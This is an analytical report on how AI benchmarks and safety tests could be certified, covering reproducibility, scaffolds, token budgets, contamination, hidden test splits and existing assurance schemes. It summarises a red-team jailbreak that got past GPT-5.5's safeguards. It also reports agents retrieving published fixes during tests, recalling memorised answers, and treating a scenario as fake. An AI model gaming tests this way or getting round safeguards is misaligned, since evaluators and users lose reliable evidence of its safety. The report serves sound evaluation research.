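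The totals also obscure some disagreement. On Singapore's scenarios, Model A met 242 of the 284 safety criteria that applied to its runs in Singapore's laboratory (85%) and 222 of 253 in Korea's (88%). (The paper gives the first figure as 80%, which does not match its own counts.) The model looks slightly safer in Korea, but there it never reached the risky step for 37 of the 290 criteria, compared with 6 in Singapore, so it had fewer chances to do something unsafe, such as leaking information in an email.

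Agreement between the institutes does not show that the scores are right, because they used the same judge and would share its errors. The same model played the user, and people who checked a tenth of the runs found that the simulated user sometimes invented facts. In a flight-booking scenario, one agent ran into a card error, treated the site as a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Two laboratories can get the same score even when the agent treats the scenario as fake. Baek and colleagues also withheld the names of the models, so a third laboratory could not reproduce the study exactly.

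### Which set-up a claim needs

A certifier who asks two laboratories to match their set-ups has to decide which set-up to use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) ties the answer to what the evaluator wants to claim:

| Claim | Scaffold and budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: a system can do a certain kind of task | The strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably choose | Tools, budget, cost, and why the set-up is a fair stand-in for real use |
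| Comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for all, with one shared scaffold or a few standard ones chosen beforehand | The shared set-up, its cost and its known limitations |
| Safeguards: a system's protections withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the type of attacker in question | The safeguards in place, the method of attack and the budget |

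OpenAI gives UK AISI's attack on GPT-5.5 as an example of a safeguard test. UK AISI's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom scaffold that applied one jailbreak throughout a conversation. The jailbreak worked across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who sent each request once, without a jailbreak, could have reported strong safeguards. The playbook leaves open how to test whether a model tends to misbehave on its own.

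Evaluators disagree about how much a fixed set-up understates a model's abilities. OpenAI argues that it often does. On OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold used compaction, which condenses the earlier parts of a long interaction so that the model keeps the information it needs. UK AISI has similar evidence on token budgets. The longest tasks need the most tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a small budget that is the same for every model can hide much of the progress between them.

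The argument for a fixed set-up is that without one, nobody can tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the scaffold. Epoch AI warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the benchmark. It recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of what models can do. Developers know their own models best, so outsiders would probably find it harder to get the best performance from them. If the best score depends on a scaffold that the developer keeps private, a second laboratory cannot reproduce it.

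OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the choice of scaffold. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models in Codex, which is reasonable because many customers use them that way. But it also suggests Codex as a shared scaffold for comparing coding agents from different developers. Codex's open code helps with reproduction, but a company is likely to build its scaffold around its own models. A certifier could check for this by running the comparison in two or three scaffolds from different companies to see whether the ranking changes.

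METR's compromise is to try several scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks, pick one that suits the model, and then run the model on a separate, larger set. The scaffold may differ between models, but the procedure is the same for all of them, and a second laboratory could follow it.

A fixed set-up can have generous limits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave every model between 5 million and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and used compaction throughout. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to an item, although a judge stopped it after three or more answers in a row with the same meaning. The resulting scores are not comparable with scores from a single submission, but another laboratory could apply the same rules.

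The right budget depends on the model. In the Network's third exercise, one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet doubling its limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no more successes. UK AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget for each test, beyond which a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Until someone finds that point, OpenAI recommends describing a score that is still rising as a lower bound.

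Large token budgets make a score expensive to reproduce. Five runs of a 500-item benchmark at 10 million tokens per attempt could use up to 25 billion tokens, and the second laboratory would have to use as many again. Evaluators can get several scores from one set of runs, though. In the third exercise, they recorded how many tokens each successful attempt had used, then worked out how many attempts would have succeeded under smaller limits. Two laboratories could use this method to compare success rates at many token limits instead of just one. The method is only approximate, because an agent told it has a small budget may work differently from one told it has a large budget.

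## Secret test data, contamination and the expiry of certificates

Outsiders need to see the test items to confirm a certifier's work or reproduce a laboratory's score, but every extra copy is another way for the items to get into a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is public, which allowed OpenAI to find the fault in pylint-4551 but also let models learn the answers. Keeping items secret protects against this, but then only the people who hold them can find their defects.

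### How testers detect contamination

A tester can check whether a model has trained on an item by asking it for details that it could only know from the item. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 each item's identifier, description, human-written fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get details from three other models: a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the item had appeared. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

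All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the task for some items. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames when given only an item's identifier.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the items in training. But OpenAI published examples, not a count, so its probe does not show how much of the benchmark had leaked. It also doesn't show how much the leak raised scores, since a model that can recite a fix under skilled questioning may not recall it while working on the task. The best clue to the effect on scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score.

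*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many items showed evidence of leakage. Human experts revealed each item's description to a model piece by piece and checked its responses for details they had not yet given it. For every model, more than 65% of the items showed clear evidence of leakage. The weakest evidence in their scheme was naming the affected file or function, which a model familiar with the project might guess. On more than 18% of the items, the model recalled part of the fix or details of the tests.

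Chen and colleagues then tested how much this knowledge helped by disguising the projects. Their software rewords the complaint, renames files and functions, reorders the code and rewrites the part near the fault, without changing the program's behaviour. The pass rates of four models fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered them more than any other single change. The disguise might have lowered scores simply by making the code harder to read, so the team also disguised tasks that arose after the models' release. Pass rates on those held steady, although the agents had to do more work. This control makes the study stronger evidence that contamination raised scores than a recall probe would be. Some of the drop may still reflect ordinary familiarity with projects such as Django, which would also help a model do real work on them.

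Contamination during a test is easier to measure, because the tester can cut the connection and run the test again. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, did this for Cursor, which makes a coding tool. With the projects' history sealed and internet access restricted, Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has an interest in criticizing other benchmarks because it promotes its own private one, but it has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own model.

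Before the change, an AI auditor had judged that Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55 of its 87 points. It lost only 14 points offline, so it could still pass roughly three quarters of the tasks whose answers it had been looking up. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report a similar result from revising the benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. A leading model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of them after they blocked GitHub. The model may have worked out those answers itself or remembered them from training, which blocking the internet doesn't prevent.

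Developers also check for contamination themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Opus 4.7 describe headline scores that leave out SWE-bench items showing signs of memorisation. This is better than ignoring the problem, but it lets a developer choose which items count towards its own score, and developers who exclude different items are no longer reporting results on the same test.

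### EVMbench and the evidence from dates

OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Most of the roughly 120 weaknesses in the benchmark come from public auditing competitions (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026).

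OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench within two weeks. Most of the competition reports date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenZeppelin puts the leading models' training cutoffs between May and August 2025, so many of the reports were probably in the training data. EVMbench blocks web access, but this only stops an agent from looking up a report during the test. It also contains a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the benchmark's files and remove them from future training data, but the original reports had been circulating without the marker for months or years.

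OpenZeppelin did not ask any model to recall a report, so it showed only that the models had an opportunity to learn the answers. It sells audits and is working on AI security tools, so it has an interest in how people judge such tests, although anyone can check the dates. Its researchers read only the items dated after August 2025, where memory was least likely to help the models, and disputed four of them.

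If the models were relying on memory, they should do worse on new material. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, collected 22 real attacks that took place after the release of every model they tested. The best agent identified the weakness in 65% of the attacks it was graded on, compared with 47.5% of the weaknesses in EVMbench. But when five agents tried to carry out the 22 attacks, every attempt failed, whereas the best score on EVMbench's exploit tasks had been 61.1%.

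Neither result settles whether EVMbench is contaminated, though the first suggests it is not and the second suggests it is. The new tasks differ from the old ones in more than age. Six of the attacks used weaknesses so simple that nearly every agent found them. The exploit tasks were stricter than EVMbench's, since agents had to gather the blockchain's state and prepare the funds themselves, without hints. The samples are also small. The 65% is 13 of 20 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%.

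New items are a fair control only if they are as hard as the old ones. The simplest way to ensure this is for the maker to write all the items together and then decide at random which to publish.

### NIST's sequestered tests

In July 2026 NIST launched a sequestered testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST presents itself as a neutral third party that can host data that its owners don't want to publish (NIST, 2026).

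A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others can't access and a task to perform on it. A model provider signs a participation agreement and submits a model that works with NIST's programming interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and posts each score with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency protects both data and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for material that is sensitive but not secret.

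The programme began with three tests, and a lower score is better on all of them. The only scores on NIST's *AITE Test Results* page come from an open model that NIST calls Example Model 1.

| Test | Size | What the model does | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots (tiny structures that can hold single electrons) | 641 images | Estimates the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
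| Human genome | 10,000 trials | Decides whether a set of genetic variants is correct | Average error rate 0.56 (0.55 to 0.57) |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Decides whether the frames show an emergency | Detection cost 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

NIST publishes the scoring rules, so outsiders can examine these numbers without seeing any data. On the quantum dot test, a program that ignored the image and always answered "one third each" would have an error of at most 0.22, and the example model did worse. On the genome test, always giving the same answer would produce an average error rate of 0.5, and the model did worse than that too. The model may be bad at reading such images, or the prompts or labels may be faulty.

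The public safety result is odd in the other direction. NIST (2026) specifies that a false alarm costs 20 times as much as a missed emergency and that emergencies make up 1% of cases, which gives

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

With at most 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66, so the model's score of 0.07 means that it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the emergencies. That is possible, but a missed emergency should presumably carry a larger penalty than a false alarm. The specification may therefore have the two penalties swapped, and the scoring software may use different ones. Only someone with the images and logs can check.

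NIST (2026) reports that four experts independently inspected all the labelled quantum dot diagrams and agreed with the labels. For the public safety dataset, people watched and annotated scripted videos, but the specification gives no figure for how often they agreed. NIST does not certify either dataset, and it warns against expecting similar results on new data.

Sequestered testing also works less well for models that stay on their developer's servers, because the test items have to be sent there. The developer could keep them unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's centre for AI standards began working on this problem with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026. A developer who supplied a dataset and then submitted a model would also have seen the items, so a certifier should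 bar developers from doing both.

### Three ways to keep a test secret

Hiding every test item best prevents models from training on them, but it makes errors in the items hardest to catch. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks, but it could not have audited tasks that only the benchmark's maker held.

A benchmark's maker can keep a **private split** by publishing some items and holding back the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a set of 100 coding tasks, keeps 76 private, and its makers also checked the tasks for overlap with 93 public datasets. If such a split is random, the public items are a fair sample of the whole set, so reviewers who found no defects in the 24 public tasks could say with 95% confidence that no more than 10 of the 100 were defective.

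A split can also reveal leaks, because a model that has trained on the public items should do better on them than on the hidden ones. But both sets must be large enough for a leak to be distinguishable from chance. For a model that passes about 70% of tasks, the gap between 24 public and 76 hidden tasks would have to exceed about 21 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 200 public and 500 hidden tasks, a gap of 7.5 points would be enough.

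An outside expert can inspect hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. In the 59-item check, the reviewer would see 12% of a 500-item benchmark, and the maker could then drop those 59 items from the scored set. The conclusion would still cover the remaining 441 because the sample was random. But everyone else has to trust the reviewer, and expert reviewers have missed many defects. The report should therefore state how many defects planted as a test the reviewer caught.

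A certifier can combine all three, with a public sample that anyone can criticise, a larger hidden set for the official scores, and a reviewer who checks the hidden set. The certifier can also publish a checksum of the hidden files at the start. The checksum reveals nothing useful about the items, but once the maker releases the files, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the reviewer approved those same files.

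### What to publish and what to withhold

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators publish the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends withholding dangerous information, details of attacks, and test items that could end up in training data.

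When evaluators withhold test items, ISED wants them to explain how they built and checked the dataset, describe it in general terms, and possibly provide some synthetic examples. The public should get enough information to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies can see more under suitable controls, and developers may need detailed findings to fix weaknesses.

This last provision conflicts with keeping a test secret. If a certifier shows a developer the 40 hidden requests on which its model misbehaved, the developer can train the model on those 40 and raise its next score without making it safer. The certifier could describe the kind of failure instead, or hand over the requests and replace them with new ones from the same pool.

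ISED also recommends withholding part of every benchmark and comparing scores on the published and hidden parts. It does not specify how much to withhold, but argues that a small amount would not help much because developers can use the published items to generate similar ones for training. If these imitations resembled the hidden items as closely as they resembled the published ones, the comparison would not reveal the training, and only new items of a different design would.

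### Why a certificate needs a version number and an end date

SWE-bench Verified lasted about 18 months, from August 2024 until OpenAI dropped it on 23 February 2026. Its replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, lasted four and a half months, until OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). A certificate with no expiry date for either benchmark would have remained in circulation after OpenAI, which had promoted both, stopped trusting the scores.

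A benchmark's name alone doesn't identify which version is meant. By October 2026 there were at least three versions of SWE-Bench Pro's public set: the original, with 731 tasks; another team's revision, called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which changed 102 tasks; and V2, which has 642 tasks. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work for the original maker, repaired or removed 480 of the original tasks to produce V2.

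The version number also has to cover the software used to run the items. Cursor had been using an older set of SWE-bench containers in which an agent could find the fix in the project's later history, and SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed that history. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores on the same items because one set of containers included the answers. Epoch AI keeps a good record on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it names the version of SWE-bench behind its containers, states that it blocks the network and deletes the later history, and keeps a dated log of changes.

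Contamination depends on the model as well as the test, so a certificate for a public benchmark should rule out contamination only for models whose training data ended before a stated date. Under that rule, a certificate issued on the day EVMbench was released could not have ruled out contamination of most of its items for the leading models.

### Triggers for re-testing

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, argue that the field lacks guidance on when to retire a benchmark, and propose criteria for retiring one fully or in part. A certificate could build in three triggers that apply before its end date:

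- Saturation: the best system fails no more items than the certificate allows to be defective. If the limit is 5%, this happens at a score of about 95%, because every remaining failure could then be the test's fault.
- A leak: someone publishes hidden items, a model recites one, or a model does much better on the public items than on the hidden ones.
- Corrected items: every correction produces a new version, and once the confirmed defects reach a stated number, the certifier draws a new sample.

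The saturation trigger would have applied to V2 immediately. Six of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested scored above 95%, and the best scored 99.4%. They argue that the benchmark is still useful for systems below the frontier, which scored as low as 87.2%, and provide a harder set of 51 tasks on which the systems' scores differ more. This is a good case for partial retirement, in which the certificate could remain valid for comparing weaker or cheaper systems but no longer cover claims about which leading system is best.

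Suppose a maker writes 700 coding tasks and a certifier randomly assigns 200 to a public set and 500 to a hidden one. Two engineers check 153 hidden tasks and find one defect, which the maker corrects. On 1 January 2027, the certifier issues a certificate for version 1.0 stating that fewer than 5% of the hidden tasks are defective. The certificate will last a year at most, with a check every quarter.

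| Date | What happens | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | The best system scores 64%, and recall probes find nothing | Leaves the certificate in force |
| 20 May | Reviewers confirm that three hidden tasks reject correct work | Approves version 1.1 and has old answers regraded. Ten confirmed defects would require a new sample, and 25 would end the certificate |
| 1 July | A new model scores 11 points higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones | Stops covering scores on the public tasks for models trained after their publication |
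| 1 October | Two systems score 97% and 96% on the hidden tasks | Limits the certificate to comparing systems that score below 95% |
| 31 December | The certificate expires | Publishes the hidden tasks and certifies version 2.0, made up of new ones |

In July the certifier runs a control, because the public tasks may have been slightly easier from the start. The control is an older model whose training ended before the tasks appeared. If it scores 3 points higher on the public tasks than on the secret ones, 3 points of the new model's 11-point gap probably come from that difference in difficulty and the other 8 from exposure. In October the two leading systems are five tasks apart, but the certificate allows up to 24 defective tasks, so it can't support a claim that one system is better.

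A year may be too long for some tests. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on SWE-Bench Pro when run offline, while Opus 4.8 lost 14, so a set-up that was adequate for one model was inadequate for a later one from the same company. The quarterly checks are meant to catch such changes, and the certifier should also run one whenever a major new model appears.

With frequent renewal, writing new tasks would probably cost far more than the review. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours each. At that rate, having two engineers check each of 153 tasks would take roughly 600 hours. A maker who could not afford to write 700 new tasks every year might hold part of the first set in reserve.

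Renewal also makes it harder to track progress, because scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable. The certifier can fix much of this by running the same five or six models on both versions before the old one expires. If those models score 12 points lower on average on the new version, readers can roughly convert scores between the two, at least for models of similar strength.

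## Existing schemes that rate or certify AI tests

None of the best-known schemes for checking AI certifies benchmarks or red-teaming datasets, though a smaller or private scheme may. NIST's sequestered testing programme keeps datasets secret but does not certify them.

Of the five organisations with the schemes closest to independent certification of AI tests, only UL Research Institutes, a US nonprofit related to the company that certifies electrical goods, rates tests. The other four are MLCommons; the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects; BSI, the British Standards Institution; and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

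| Scheme | What it assesses | Against what | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' Benchmark and BenchRisk | Tests | A list of 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead its users | Scores for 26 benchmarks, but no certificates |
| AILuminate Global Assurance Program | AI systems | MLCommons' own benchmarks | Announced, with no known labels |
| Appia Foundation | AI models, systems, applications and processes | Specifications that its members will write | Founded in June 2026 |
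| BSI's AI Performance mark | A model, its training data and its reported results | International standards on bias, robustness and machine learning | First marks awarded |
| AI Tester Accreditation Programme | Firms that test AI systems | Singapore's testing guidelines and business criteria | First firms accredited |

### The Benchmarks' Benchmark and BenchRisk

The Benchmarks' Benchmark, or B2, began as a check on AILuminate. According to MLCommons, participants in its AI risk working group developed B2 with researchers from UL Research Institutes to find out which benchmarks are most reliable, then began extending it to other benchmarks. UL Research Institutes does not appear to have published B2's method or results separately.

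BenchRisk probably grew out of B2. Sean McGregor, who spoke for UL Research Institutes at AILuminate's launch, is the first author of *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, the paper that introduced BenchRisk. The first two benchmarks McGregor's team scored were AILuminate and its predecessor.

BenchRisk borrows its approach from engineers who study how aircraft and other complex systems fail. A failure mode is any way a benchmark could give its user faulty information for a real decision, such as whether a chatbot is safe to deploy. The team started with problems MLCommons had noticed in version 0.5 of its safety benchmark, added those that came up during work on AILuminate, and then reviewed the bias test BBQ. It next reviewed BetterBench's criteria and added five failure modes and 19 precautions, which it calls mitigations. Later benchmarks added much less. The list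 now has 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, and anyone can propose more.

Each failure mode belongs to at least one of five dimensions:

- Longevity: the benchmark stays useful over time, for example because developers cannot train on its items.
- Correctness: the scores are not biased for or against particular models.
- Comprehensiveness: the items cover the uses that the makers claim.
- Consistency: the scores vary little by chance.
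- Intelligibility: users can understand what the scores mean.

Team members used their own judgement to give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1. A severity of 0.75 or more counts as catastrophic, meaning the benchmark could lose all its usefulness at once. The likelihood always starts at 1, on the pessimistic assumption that a failure will happen unless the benchmark's makers have acted to prevent it. The risk is severity times likelihood.

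Each mitigation removes a fixed fraction of the severity, the likelihood or both. The benchmark earns credit for the risk removed:

credit = S − S × (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)… × (1 − l₁)(1 − l₂)…

Here S is the failure mode's severity, and s and l are the fractions by which each mitigation reduces severity and likelihood.

Failure mode 46, for example, is that developers can run the benchmark an unlimited number of times and so keep adjusting a model until its score rises. The team put its severity at 0.8 and its likelihood starts at 1, so the starting risk is 0.8. Mitigation 67, restricting testing on demand, cuts the likelihood by 70% in the team's judgment and leaves the severity unchanged. MLCommons restricts testing on AILuminate, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 out of a possible 0.8. WinoGrande, a public set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, has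 no such restriction and earns nothing. A second precaution that halved AILuminate's remaining likelihood would lower the risk to 0.12 and raise the credit to 0.68, so each further precaution adds less credit than the one before.

Benchmark makers can deal with the same failure in different ways. In failure mode 25, which has a severity of 0.9, a developer builds a benchmark's judge or answer key into a product to filter the product's replies. AILuminate earns about 0.7 because MLCommons keeps the judge secret. WinoGrande earns about 0.8 because its scoring only compares answers with a list, and no developer would have a legitimate reason to build that list into a product.

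The team adds up the credits in each dimension and converts the total to a scale on which 100 means that the makers have removed all the known risk. These are the scores of seven of the 26 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 | 61 |
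| WinoGrande | 4 | 68 | 33 | 86 | 65 | 51 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 | 43 |
| MLCommons safety benchmark 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 | 41 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 52 | 37 | 61 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

Longevity was the weakest dimension, and 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less on it. Most came from academics, who publish their items so that others can reproduce their results. The two exceptions were AILuminate and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Even with restricted access, competitors ran their systems on the private ARC-AGI puzzles about 10,000 times over four years, and the organisers now suspect the systems have become tuned to those particular puzzles.

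### How far to trust BenchRisk's scores

AILuminate came first in the BenchRisk ranking, which one of its makers helped to produce. Its makers' experience also supplied many of the first failure modes, and McGregor's team acknowledges that this probably favours the benchmarks it scored early. But version 0.5 of the same safety benchmark was scored first and got only 41, and BBQ, which also shares an author with BenchRisk, got 49. Favouritism therefore can't fully explain AILuminate's lead.

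The team's data collection is a more serious problem for the ranking. For three benchmarks, the makers entered the answers and the team confirmed them. For the others, two reviewers worked from public documents, so a maker would get no credit for a precaution it never wrote about. The two groups' scores are therefore not directly comparable.

Reviewers also disagree. Five members of the team separately decided which of the 196 mitigations BBQ's makers had adopted. They were unanimous on 117 and split three to two on 46 (nearly a quarter). Many of the disagreements came from reviewers' mistakes or from questions that required subjective judgement. The majority's answers were generally closer to those of one of BBQ's makers than a single reviewer's were, so a certifier using this method would need several reviewers per benchmark.

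BetterBench adds up credits, which can hide a fatal flaw. If a dimension has one failure mode with a severity of 0.9 and nine with a severity of 0.4, a benchmark whose makers completely prevent the nine but ignore the severe one would score 80 on that dimension. BetterBench reports each benchmark's lowest dimension score alongside the mean, which shows when a whole dimension is weak but not when a single failure mode within it could ruin the test.

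BenchRisk mostly gives credit for precautions, and nobody on its team checked a sample of items for errors. Neither SWE-bench nor FrontierMath is among the 26 benchmarks it ranks, so the ranking can't show whether the method would have given any warning of the defects auditors found in them. Another problem is that AILuminate earns points for the same secrecy that keeps outsiders from checking its judge.

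The team found no significant relationship between BenchRisk's scores and BetterBench's. BetterBench scored GPQA far above MMLU, at 11.0 to 5.5 out of 15, while BenchRisk put them only three points apart out of 100. The team reasonably attributes this to the schemes measuring different things, since BetterBench rewards makers for publishing their data and BenchRisk penalises them for it. But a buyer deciding whether to rely on GPQA would get different answers from the two schemes. A certifier would first have to decide whether its certificate is for researchers, who need open data, or for people making product decisions, who need scores that developers can't inflate.

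The team tried to test its longevity scores by looking at how quickly models had improved on seven benchmarks. Progress was slowest on the private version of ARC-AGI, as expected from its high score, but the team says the sample is far too small to support a conclusion.

BenchRisk is also moving away from outside assessment. Its team expects benchmark makers' own answers to a questionnaire to replace its scores, and will not require evidence for them. The team argues that a statement in a paper is no better evidence than the same statement in a questionnaire, since the maker wrote both. This is true, but an outsider who inspects the test items or tries to obtain the hidden files has better evidence than either. Without such inspections, BenchRisk would be a good self-certification form, and its list of failure modes would be a useful starting point for someone else's certificate.

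### Schemes that assess AI systems and the companies behind them

MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program in February 2026, with backers including KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. Under the plan, developers would run practice tests on AILuminate's private benchmarks while tuning their systems, then take an official test. MLCommons would turn the official result into a risk label for buyers without technical training. It also plans versions for particular regions, languages and industries. No system appears to have received a label yet.

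MLCommons points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how companies manage AI, covers procedures but doesn't specify how to measure whether a model's risks are acceptable. A label based on test results would help fill this gap. But the label would describe only the AI system, and a buyer would still have to trust AILuminate's items and judge, which no outside body has certified. Selling tests as a service could also weaken the benchmark. AILuminate received credit for failure mode 46 because developers cannot run it whenever they like, so MLCommons would have to limit the number of official tests.

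The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June, plans to turn international standards into open specifications that others can use to assess AI models, systems, applications and processes. Its 13 initial members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens, Mastercard and the testing company Nemko. At the launch, the foundation had published a white paper but no specifications.

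The specifications will come in modules, and companies will be able to reuse one another's evidence. If a developer shows that its model meets a module, a bank that builds a loan adviser on that model won't have to show it again. But if the developer's evidence were a score on a benchmark with the defects of SWE-Bench Pro, every company that reused it would repeat the error. Appia's members could prevent this by requiring that such evidence come from a test that an outsider has checked. They have announced no such requirement, although the plans include testing criteria and evaluation guidelines.

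BSI's AI Performance Mark comes closest to certifying a score. BSI's assessors examine a model and its training data, and verify that the maker has accurately reported the model's results, including measures of bias and of robustness (how well the model copes with unfamiliar data). BSI announced in January that the company iVolution had received the mark for its product LAIM (*iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark*, 2026).

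The BSI mark certifies the model and its maker's honesty about it. A company that truthfully reported a 70% score on a defective benchmark could presumably still earn the mark, because the model would perform as reported. The announcement also describes the mark in broader terms than BSI's check supports. BSI checks whether the maker has reported its measures of bias accurately, and an accurate report could reveal a large bias. Yet the announcement describes the mark as verifying that systems "are not influenced by AI bias", and iVolution's managing partner presents it as a reason for company boards to rely on the product.

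BSI added three services in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. One prepares makers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the EU AI Act. Another certifies how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. The third tests finished applications, such as chatbots, for accuracy, toxicity and other qualities. In *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, BSI promises an evaluation against "defined, measurable criteria", but customers have to trust BSI on the quality of the test questions and scoring.

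BSI also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies in the UK and the Netherlands have recognised its competence to do so. BSI (2025) contrasts this with a "wild west" of unaccredited firms that sell AI audits. BSI competes with those firms, but accreditation is a real difference because an outside body has assessed the auditor's competence. BSI's accreditation covers certifying how companies manage AI and would not make it an accredited judge of benchmarks.

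### Singapore's accreditation of testers

Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme checks the firms that run AI tests. A government minister announced it on 18 May 2026, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The AI Verify Foundation has since launched the programme and accredited a first batch of firms.

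The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out criteria for accrediting firms that test AI systems. Assessors compare a firm's technical services with published guidelines, such as Singapore's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. They also examine the firm's record, finances and capacity to do the work, and the firm must commit to doing business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee the safety of any system the firm has tested, and that a test does not cover later changes to the system.

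Only companies that offer a testing service can qualify, so a company that sells only a testing product, such as a benchmark, cannot apply. Accreditation also does not cover the benchmarks that a company uses, although competent testers are more likely to notice a faulty one.

Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April as a new part of the existing series on testing AI. It would standardise methods of benchmarking and red-teaming for generative AI, so that results are easier to reproduce and compare. A certifier could use such a standard to check how a laboratory ran a test, but it would help with checking the test itself only if the final text also set requirements for the items and the judge.

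### Who might ask for certified tests

Regulators, buyers and insurers all have reasons to want sound tests, but the evidence so far shows demand mainly for assurance about AI systems and very little for assurance about the tests.

*AI benchmarking* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, comes closest to an official request for certification. It concludes that policymakers should help assess which benchmarks people can trust. Certification would be one way to do this, but the paper is a recommendation, and the EU has since reduced the immediate pressure on companies. Biometric Update reports that the EU postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027. In the US, six companies have pledged to use outside evaluators, who may choose any test. According to NPR, the document containing the pledge signalled that there would be no government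 regulation for now.

The main evidence about buyers is a survey by the polling company FocalData, cited by BSI, in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. BSI sells validation, and leaders who would trust a validated tool more may not pay extra for it. In Singapore, companies have gone further and submitted real products for testing. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the foundation's testing programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors.

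The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance industry, which added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimates that this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The total is a poor measure of demand for outside checks because independent assessors make up a relatively small part of the industry, and the estimate does not separate out work on benchmarks.

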